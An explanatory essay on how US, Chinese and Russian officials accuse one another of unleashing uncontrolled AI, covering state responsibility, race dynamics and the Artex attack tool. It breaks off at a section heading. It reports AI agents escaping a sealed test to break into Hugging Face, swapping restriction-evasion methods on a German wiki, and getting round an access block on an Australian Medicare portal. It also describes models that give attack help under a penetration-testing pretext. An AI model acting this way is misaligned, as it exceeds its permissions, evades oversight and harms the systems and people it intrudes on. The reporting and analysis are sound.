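# Accusations that one country is unleashing uncontrolled AI, and their effect on international competition

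## What the accusation means

In 2026 China and Russia accused the United States of letting dangerous artificial intelligence loose, and the United States accused China of the same. On 11 March Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, warned that unrestricted military use of AI by the United States risked "technological runaway", according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that any AI-based attack now comes from Chinese models that have spread around the world, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

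Jiang Bin objected to what an army lets software decide, while Bessent objected to models that companies had published. Neither, in those remarks, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control, although that is what many researchers mean by uncontrolled AI. The phrase covers at least four charges, each of which needs its own evidence and, if true, puts the blame on someone different.

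### Who builds the models

Companies, mostly in two countries, build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI division. In China the names that recur are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. (Since September 2026 the US government has called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. In official American usage this is simply another name for AI. Academic writers use the same word for machines far beyond human ability.)

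American companies are ahead, with more computing power and better chips. The US government keeps the best chips from China through export controls, which are laws that require permission to sell or provide a technology abroad. Most American companies also keep the workings of their models secret. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) describes how Chinese companies have pursued wide adoption with cheaper open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files, run them and alter them, so its maker cannot recall it.

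Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Chinese models also appeal to users because of their price, though people sometimes overstate this advantage. Asianet Newsable's *Bessent Says Trump Administration Will Scrutinize Open Source AI Models* gives July 2026 figures for the average cost of a task on one independent test: $0.95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi cost about a third as much as Claude but only 9 per cent less than OpenAI's model.

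### Four charges

Loss of control is the charge closest to the ordinary meaning of "uncontrolled AI". It means that an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. To prove it, an accuser needs a record of an incident that shows what people told the system to do, what it did, and how long they took to stop it. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps by themselves, using software and the internet. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, but the agents exploited a flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get secret information that would help them in the test. Responsibility for such a case starts with the company that ran the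 test. It may extend to an individual engineer who set up the environment carelessly or ignored an alarm. It reaches the government only if the government ran or ordered the test, or had a duty to prevent it. Bessent took a similar view in September, when he told CNBC that people, not AI, are responsible and that developers should expect no liability shield from Washington, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerine*.

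The second charge is that companies release models without guardrails, the training, filters and rules meant to keep a model from doing harmful things. Such a model can do harm while obeying its user perfectly. Testers can check for guardrails by asking the model for help with, say, a cyberattack. They have to test an open-weight model both as published and after someone has tried to strip the guardrails out. Here the maker has given control away rather than lost it. The company is responsible for the release, whoever removed the guardrails for removing them, and the attacker for the attack. Bessent's remark in November is an accusation of this kind, but it identifies the attackers only by the origin of their tools. Chinese developers reply that open files let security teams inspect and modify a model for defensive work, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk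 of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Jiang Bin's complaint was about armed forces that use AI without limits, and a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. He was responding to reports that the US Defence Department had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then blacklisted the company. Such a demand shows that a government wants no limits set by its supplier, but not what limits it sets for itself. The charge would be true if an order, a rule or an operation left the decision to use force to a machine. Even that is hard to establish, because the two countries have no common definition of human control. BOL News' *US-China military AI race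 raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged them to agree on one, since without it both could claim that humans remain in charge while allowing very different degrees of autonomy.

The fourth charge is that a state refuses to regulate AI or slow it down. It is true if the government knows of a serious danger, has the power to act and declines to. The public record often shows whether a government has done this. On 14 September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for new guardrails, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. By then, members of Congress had proposed bills ranging from emergency shutdown powers to a legal pause. American officials make the same charge against China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Beijing had "already rejected" a slowdown. The real disagreement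 is over whether refusing is wrong. Trump argues that new rules would help China overtake the United States, which is an argument against unilateral restraint, meaning slowing down or giving up an option without a rival's promise to do the same.

Proof that an AI system has escaped control does not prove that the government failed to regulate it, or the reverse. A strictly regulated laboratory can still have an escape, and a country with no regulation may avoid one for years by luck.

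### From a company to a country

Officials readily attribute a company's actions to its country. In July 2026, days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, promised to look at "how China is proliferating AI development", as quoted in Herald Business' *US Treasury chief vows probe into Chinese AI models over IP theft*. When do the actions of a company's model justify an accusation against its country?

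The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body, drafted articles that set out when a state is legally responsible for conduct. A politician's accusation need not meet this legal standard, but the standard is useful for assessing the accusation. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its army, even when they exceed their orders. A state is generally not responsible for the conduct of private persons or companies, according to the commentary that the human rights institute IHRDA reproduces. The exceptions are narrow. A state is responsible for a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while the company is exercising it. A state is also responsible for private conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

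Control here means control of the specific operation. In the 1980s the United States financed and supported the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but not for everything the contras did, because general dependence and support were not enough to establish control. Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, on state-owned enterprises, notes that ownership or general control does not by itself make a company's act the state's. So even if a state wholly owned an AI laboratory, an accuser would still need evidence that the state ordered the operation.

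The commentary excludes conduct that was only incidental to a state's operation and that escaped its direction. If a contractor's AI agent went out of control during government work, the state might therefore avoid responsibility, but it would probably be responsible for the same malfunction in a system its army operated. This is an inference, since the articles deal with persons and groups, not software, and no court has tested it.

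A dispute over distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, shows how officials link companies' conduct to their government. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. The agencies said the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Being aware of the extraction is much less than ordering or controlling it. Awareness could support a complaint that Beijing failed to stop its companies, which is different from a complaint that it directed them. The sanctions and export restrictions that Bessent had threatened in July were for firms, according to Güldoğan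 (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*.

That leaves failure to regulate. Under the articles, an omission is wrongful only if the state had an obligation to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have such an obligation towards AI that might threaten human survival. They base it on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content and that no legal framework yet addresses the threat. If they are right, the duty binds both the United States and China; otherwise the complaint is political or moral rather than legal. Either way, the accusation against a government that leaves a laboratory unregulated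 is that it failed to act, not that it broke into anyone's computers itself.

A government may also not know what its companies' systems have done. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report such incidents.

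### Why governments speak of a race

"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September. Such language reflects the belief that AI may soon speed up its own development, so that a small lead becomes an unbeatable one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how this belief took hold in Washington, where in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. American politicians also invoke China in domestic debates to argue for light regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes, and Bessent's remark seemed aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

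Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, at least towards superintelligence in the academic sense. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. One reason, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, is that Chinese companies are short of computing power and regard self-improving AI as a long way off. The competition for customers is real. But two governments can also end up in a race that neither planned, through two mechanisms.

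One is the security dilemma. Suppose a government pays for more powerful models because it fears falling behind. Its rival can see the spending but not the motive, and must consider that the models might be used in an attack. So the rival speeds up, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both are now less safe, though each was only trying to protect itself. Rendall and colleagues argue that the dilemma is especially bad with AI because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, and tests of a model's abilities are often wrong.

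The racing incentive is the gain that a developer or state expects from sacrificing safety for speed because a rival may get there first. Testing takes time and staff, and if a developer has a close competitor, the delay may also lose it the whole prize. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this choice between safety and speed into a formal model in 2016. The incentive does not require fear of attack, so two companies in the same city can face it as easily as two superpowers.

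An accusation of recklessness could lead to talks or to more competition, because an official who thinks the other country's AI is dangerous may decide either that both countries share the danger and should talk, or that the careful side has to win. Bessent drew the second conclusion in November, when he said that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the fullest version of this case in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader uses its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

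Useful talks between the two sides depend on what each can learn about the other. Transparency means letting a rival or the public learn about one's capabilities, safeguards or accidents. Verification is stricter and means checking that the other side does what it promised, without having to trust it. Sacks has said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The planned incident channel requires less than verification. It is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival.

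There are three positions on the accusation. Critics of the United States say it is the reckless party because its companies' agents have escaped, its military wants no outside limits and its president opposes new rules. Critics of China answer that Chinese companies are spreading powerful models that nobody can recall, and that their government tolerates this. A third group thinks the accusation itself does the damage. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warn that the two countries' race could drive humanity "off a cliff", and Rendall and colleagues fear that China may start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

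## The case against the United States

China's ambassador to Russia, Zhang Hanhui, made the bluntest version of the charge in April 2025, a year before the disputes of 2026. "To maintain its dominance, the US has left AI unchecked," he said, according to TASS's *Uncontrolled AI growth in US could doom humanity*. He argued that American developers mostly follow profit and that the result could be a catastrophe for all humanity. As evidence, he cited American chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and a man who had used ChatGPT in planning to blow up a Cybertruck in Las Vegas.

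Those cases are evidence of weak guardrails, but they fall far short of a catastrophe for humanity. Zhang also used the column to promote an alternative, praising China's safety rules and DeepSeek's open-source model, as Inc. Russia reported. The officials who took up the accusation in 2026 had more events to cite. One American company had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military AI, and later in the year another admitted that its agents had broken into other people's systems.

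### The Pentagon and its supplier

In early 2026 Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one running on its classified systems, according to Dawn. When Anthropic kept refusing to allow its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hours later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. He barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from any commercial activity with the company, and gave the Pentagon six months to switch. The Pentagon also confirmed it had cleared Grok, Elon Musk's AI system, for classified use. The dispute began days before American forces struck Iran.

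Jiang Bin warned of "technological runaway" on 11 March, when a reporter asked him about the Pentagon's demand and about reports that US forces had relied heavily on AI tools against Venezuela and Iran. China's defence ministry (国防部) published the exchange in Chinese and English in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. Jiang objected to unrestricted use of AI, to turning it against other countries' sovereignty, and to giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death". He said that such choices erode ethical restraint and accountability in war, and that the world of the film *The Terminator* could one day come true. Dawn mentioned the film in its headline, but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua left it out of its report, *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026).

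In *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the Fudan scholar Tianjiao Jiang (2026) made the argument in more detail than a spokesman's answer allowed. He argued that large language models are still too unpredictable and insecure for lethal autonomous weapons, and that their errors on a battlefield could cause humanitarian disasters and widen a conflict. He added that an American push to integrate AI deeply into its forces could start a global arms race.

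Jiang Bin gave no details of what US forces did beyond the reports mentioned in the reporter's question, and he identified no strike in which software made the decision to kill. He also did not describe what China's own forces leave to software. The English version of his answer, unlike the Chinese one, includes the principle that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, which would apply equally to China and the United States.

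### Two articles from the Ministry of State Security

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September he published an article in the journal of China's internet regulator that listed six risks from AI. Under the second, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they mark a stage at which AI greatly speeds up the search for software flaws and the writing of malware, and so endangers China's critical information infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, found no example of an attack in the article.

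Chen's complaint is therefore about what American AI can do, and it fits none of the usual charges well. The charge of missing guardrails, for example, does not fit Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 well. In June the company said that Mythos 5, the successor to an earlier Mythos model, had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 first through a restricted programme, in collaboration with the US government, and gave the public Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional guardrails.

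Beijing may see that caution as part of the problem, since the American government's partners get a powerful tool for finding flaws and Chinese defenders presumably do not. Chen did not say this about Mythos, but HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that the fourth of his risks is that countries with a lead in AI use blacklists, technology controls and closed-source products to hold others back. He complains both that American AI is dangerous and that Americans will not share it, which is consistent because a rival's tool is more threatening to a country that cannot obtain one like it.

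Western governments agree with him about the capability. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin notes that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but that nobody has yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

Chen came closest to Jiang Bin's charge when he wrote, under his sixth risk, that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one in the US-Israeli conflict with Iran. He presented this as a change in warfare that China must prepare for. His article opens by describing AI as an arena of great-power rivalry in which China must "firmly retain the initiative", as translated by Cowhig in *2026* (2026). It ends with a promise to oppose "hegemonism and technological barriers", as quoted in China Daily's *Minister calls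 for AI risk control system* (2026). Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concludes that Chen sees AI's dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry.

Chen did not mention China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Earlier in the year, Martin's news service had reported on leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The second case weakens Chen's portrayal of American AI as a threat to China alone. It also gives some support to a complaint he did not make,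 about the guardrails on American models, because Claude's failed to stop the group.

On 17 September Chen's ministry published a second article, this one directly about loss of control. It described how OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and used it to exchange ways of evading restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) quotes the ministry as writing that when many agents teach one another such methods, "a breach has already emerged in the safety boundaries of artificial intelligence". The ministry also complained about secrecy. The companies involved had reportedly noticed the activity within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and similar activity appeared on another site within months.

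Of the Chinese statements, this one has the best evidence, though none of it came from the ministry itself. The ministry criticised companies and, in the Global Times account, did not mention the US government. It advised readers to limit what agents may do, to stop them at once when they exceed their permissions and to keep the records.

Other Chinese state media have ranged from sober to combative. 胡 (2026) described the accidents in the Science and Technology Daily article *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗*, drawing on OpenAI's own reports and American journalism, and concluded that both neglecting safety and worrying about it too much would be unwise. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), state television's 央视新闻 said that the July break-in at Hugging Face had happened in the United States but that all countries would have to answer the questions it raised.

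*Who's watching the machines?* (2026), published in the magazine Beijing Review in August, went further. It linked the break-in to reports of American military AI in Venezuela, noted that the United States prefers industry to regulate itself, and credited Chinese technology with neutralising the attack. Hugging Face described a smaller role for Chinese technology. According to NDTV's *Explained*, the company said it had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the intrusion after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

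### Moscow's objection to a name

Trump announced the name "super intelligence" on 22 September, before the UN General Assembly, and argued that "artificial" gives the false impression that the technology is not real. According to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, objected on 12 October that the new term departs from "human-centeredness", a principle that includes human control over significant decisions. He also linked the term to Trump's aim of winning the AI race.

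Alimov accuses Washington of putting dominance ahead of control, a version of the complaint that a state refuses to restrain AI. His is the weakest of the official statements as evidence, because renaming "superintelligence" does not hand any decision to a machine. The rest of his remarks were about who gets the technology. Russia wants access without discrimination and cooperation on open-source models, and it opposes unilateral sanctions and "technological colonialism", according to ПРАЙМ's *Москва озабочена переименованием США понятия "суперинтеллект* (2026). In July, well before the renaming, he had similarly insisted that AI must not serve a narrow circle of privileged states and corporations, as reported in РИА Новости's *Отдельные страны и компании не должны монополизировать ИИ, заявили в МИД* (2026). In October he added the principle of human control, but he did not apply it to the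 war between Russia and Ukraine, where AI-powered drones are in use, as Beijing Review had noted.

### The argument as a whole

None of these officials made the whole argument, but their statements and the public record together support a stronger one than any of them offered:

- American companies have the most capable models. A more capable agent can get round more barriers, so the worst accidents are likely to happen first in American laboratories.
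- The companies admit that such accidents have begun. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed, in a report quoted in PJ Media's *Sam Altman's Most Serious Warning About AI Yet. Is It Hype?* (2026).
- The effects cross borders. OpenAI's agents turned up on a German wiki and an Australian government portal.
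- The government best placed to slow these companies down has refused. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said on 13 September, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The next day he warned against killing the goose that lays the golden eggs, as reported in JC's *China* (2026).

If all these claims are right, most of the danger to everyone comes from the United States, and people in other countries face it without a vote in US elections.

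Many Americans accept most of these points. In the Los Angeles Times' *What we learned about AI last week should terrify all of us* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that AI models are now "doing felonies by themselves", and the columnist who interviewed him added that even China has stronger national regulations than the United States. The Singaporean newspaper 联合早报's *专家：若不加强安全保障 先进AI可能带来致命后果* reports that Paul Christiano, a senior adviser at the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, wrote on 9 September that the risk of losing control of AI far beyond human ability had become urgent. He wrote that most people might die if it happened. The day before, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

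These critics know the industry from the inside and gain nothing from an American defeat, so their support for the accusation carries more weight than a rival government's. But they worry mostly about future systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent but considers the risk from current models low, 胡 reports. Christiano wants all countries, including China, to coordinate their pace, whereas China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call to slow down by complaining of "fearmongering".

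The word "unchecked" is too strong. Trump says the country can already regulate AI companies and hold people accountable for misusing the technology, according to HírTV's *Ki ellenőrzi a mesterséges intelligenciát?* (2026). His adviser David Sacks adds that a company would face enormous liability if its model carried out a destructive cyberattack. The government also tests frontier models at the centre where Christiano works. But liability takes effect only after the damage is done. The Los Angeles Times columnist contrasts this with aircraft and medicines, which makers may not sell until they have shown them to be safe. Because an AI accident might be irreversible, aircraft and medicines are the better comparison.

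The accidents establish that agents can escape a test environment and do unauthorised things to outsiders. That is enough for the charge of loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it falls far short of Zhang's catastrophe. In *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, the Chinese commentator 郑 (2026) finds it odd that American companies issue warnings and keep racing, and he criticises Trump's side for dismissing warnings from the people who build the technology. But he also argues that misbehaviour under particular test conditions does not show that AI in general is out of control. 联合早报's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* similarly distinguishes one intrusion from a system that could hold on to resources and keep humans from intervening.

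Comparing countries by their known accidents is also problematic, because most of those accidents were disclosed by American companies or found by American researchers. If a more secretive laboratory had the same accidents, its critics would have nothing to cite. Models made outside the United States can escape too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American companies deserve only partial credit for openness, though. OpenAI did not promptly publish what it knew about the wiki, and the *New York Times* reported an attempted intrusion at the US education department based on findings by Transluce, an outside research company.

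The accusers would benefit if American AI development faltered. Yet in their published remarks neither the Chinese officials nor Alimov asked American companies to slow down. Jiang Bin asked for human control and a central role for the United Nations, while Chen and Alimov wanted an end to technology barriers. Ending those barriers would help their countries catch up but would do little to contain an agent that escapes from a California laboratory. OpenAI's own reports support the accusation about its agents, whatever Beijing's motives are.

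### Complaints from outside the rivalry

Australia had a direct grievance. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines was refused access by a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. It sent the notice by email to a department's general address.

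Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then told reporters that the company had taken "way too long". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the breach a warning about technology developed "without safeguards and without guardrails in place", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

Marles was speaking about a technology and a company and did not accuse the United States, though Beijing could have used the same words. He also told Australians that the impact was "relatively minor", since the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both his criticism and this reassurance in *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

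The Australian government's inquiry will examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies noticed nothing before the company's email. Officials obtained a technical briefing from OpenAI and details of the flaw, and closed the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the services minister, Katy Gallagher, had the statistics moved to a better-protected government platform. Chen, by contrast, named two models but no incident, so American companies had nothing specific to investigate or repair.

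Australia has its own reasons to be gentle. It wants investment from the same companies, and Marles had met Altman in California earlier in September to discuss working together. It also has no federal oversight of AI models, according to Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney.

Australia's wider aim is common rules. On 21 September it and more than 20 other countries, including Singapore, backed a call by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, for control of frontier AI models. Three days later Albanese told the UN General Assembly that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it" and cited the Medicare breach as an argument for international standards.

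## The case against China

American officials and developers have three main fears about Chinese AI: that Chinese open-weight models give anyone the ability to hack, that a Chinese laboratory could have a serious accident and conceal it, and that an authoritarian state with the lead would endanger other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also manages the US relationship with China on AI, has pressed the complaint about open models hardest. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the fullest argument that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Both conclude that the United States has to stay ahead.

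### Models that nobody can recall

In July Bessent complained mainly of theft. He said that the administration supported open-source models but that Chinese ones had to meet the same standard as U.S. models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*. On 12 November, at an event of the conservative Heritage Foundation, he called Chinese models dangerous because "they don't have guardrails on them". He predicted "a big incident somewhere in the world", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). On 20 November he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models. He still wanted to reduce the risks without cutting ties with Beijing, Folha de Pernambuco reported.

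There is a stronger argument behind these remarks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an attacker's account and tighten the filters for all users on the same day. It can do none of this once the model's files are on the attacker's computer.

China's best models score about as well on tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Suppose that half a year after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, a Chinese company builds an equally capable model and publishes the files, as most Chinese developers do with their best models. Anthropic's restriction would then have delayed the wide availability of such a model by about six months, even if nobody in Beijing meant any harm.

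The argument that open-weight models cannot be recalled applies equally to American ones, but Bessent does not oppose open release in general. On 15 September he told a congressional committee that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He also wanted them as a check on the large American laboratories, which he accused of trying to capture their regulators. His complaint against China in particular therefore depends on Chinese models having weaker guardrails, and on those guardrails still mattering after an attacker has had the chance to remove them.

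### Artex

The best evidence for the charge is Artex, a free program that lets AI agents carry out most of a computer break-in by themselves. A Chinese security engineer, whom the *Wall Street Journal* identified as Li Puhua, published it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI dates the release to July 2026, and some press reports date it to August. Li meant it for authorised security tests, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. The Chinese security company ThreatBook says Artex began as a personal project of one of its engineers.

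Li took Artex down on 8 October after reports of abuse. Li denied any link to the attacks and called malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent" (quoted in Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). By then programmers had copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to researchers at the software company Datadog. In November Cox found several people still sharing it, and a commercial edition is also circulating.

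In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours, and that Artex let people with little technical skill attack many organisations at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The victims included banks, governments, hospitals, and defence and semiconductor companies. Researchers at the security firm Censys had counted more than 1,600 installations visible on the open internet, and the FBI thought the true number was probably much higher.

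In its alert, the FBI blamed a range of malicious actors for using ARTEX and named no government, as Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* points out. Companies went further, and the attributions below come from Freedom Bunker, Soha and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

| Attack | Who attributed it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise's cloud backup service, followed by attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems | Microsoft | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state |
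| About 140 targets breached in 11 days | CrowdStrike | Vapor Panda, a Chinese group |
| Large-scale theft of the keys that give access to AI models | Amazon, with moderate confidence | Several separate groups linked to China |
| Banks and other financial firms | Microsoft | Storm-3358, a group in Cambodia that hacks for money |
| South Korean financial institutions, with data on about 67,000 people stolen | FBI | No government named |

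In December the accusation extended to the Chinese state. On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that US officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of American government systems. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), officials had suspected China in November and had since become more confident. The hackers had reached the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use for warrants and background checks, as well as systems at the Agriculture Department and the CIA. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

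The officials who spoke to the *Times* were unnamed, and no agency has formally confirmed that China was involved. The FBI and the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, declined to comment. China's embassy in Washington said that the country "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities" and objected to "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The embassy also called for new international rules. Beijing routinely denies such accusations, so its denial is weak evidence of whether China was involved.

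President Trump treated the breaches as ordinary espionage. "It's life. We spy on China, they spy on us," he said, according to Hindustan Times, adding that he thought Americans were better at it. He more or less took Chinese involvement for granted, but his view fits awkwardly with his Treasury secretary's warnings, because spies who use a tool successfully have not lost control of it.

### What Artex proves

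Artex shows that withdrawing code after its release does not stop attacks. Li took the code down within about three months of publishing it, but the attacks continued. Artex is a program rather than an AI model, but a model's files spread in the same way.

It also provides some official evidence about guardrails. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' machines that investigators analysed, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI said this was because the models are capable and cheap and show a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing", meaning that an attacker who claims to be doing an authorised security test meets little resistance. This supports Bessent far better than anything he has said himself. But it concerns only one family of models and one pretext, and the low price would attract criminals even if the guardrails were better.

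Artex has no model of its own. Users connect it to an outside one, and can choose Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT as easily as DeepSeek. Artex would still run without Chinese models, though attackers would pay more and probably meet more refusals.

The program's origin does not make it an act of the Chinese state. One engineer published it, and no public evidence so far suggests that Beijing ordered or directed the release. If Chinese intelligence officers carried out the December breaches, however, China is responsible for them under the ordinary rule that a state answers for the acts of its own organs. But the offence would then be spying, using an AI system that did what its users wanted.

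State hackers are also a poor example of the danger of missing guardrails. An intelligence service has engineers who can strip the guardrails from an open model or do without a public model. Guardrails are most likely to stop criminals with little skill, so the group in Cambodia is better evidence for Bessent's complaint than the breach at the CIA.

Even for spies, Artex mostly changes how fast they can work. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the *Times* that China's security services are often among the first to adopt a better tool. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes offensive cyber tools, said that users of such programs give up stealth and depth for speed. Artex usually tries known flaws that the victim has failed to fix, so defenders bear some of the responsibility. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee,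 responded to the breaches by calling on the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost many staff to job cuts.

### "Any" attack

Bessent's claim that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models is false if taken literally. The group that included two undergraduates in Hunan used Claude to find unknown flaws in a security product. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an incident monitor entry that AI software summarised from the press, reports that Chinese hackers more than doubled their attacks with DeepSeek's help. But it also names ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code among the tools that hackers used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's own, and no criminal was directing them.

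Bessent has also not produced evidence for particular cases. On 12 November he linked a Chinese model to Iranian cyberattacks that had shut down supermarket refrigerators in France. Chinese state media denied the link, and Bessent offered no evidence for it, according to Freedom Bunker.

Still, the number of known cases probably understates the misuse of Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI can see what customers do on their servers, and they publish reports when they catch someone misusing their models. When a criminal runs a DeepSeek model on a private machine, the misuse comes to light only if investigators obtain the machine. When they did so with Artex, they found mostly Chinese models. It would have been accurate to claim that attackers who use Artex tend to prefer Chinese models, partly because of their weak guardrails. American companies would still have had to explain the remaining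 cases.

### An accident that nobody reports

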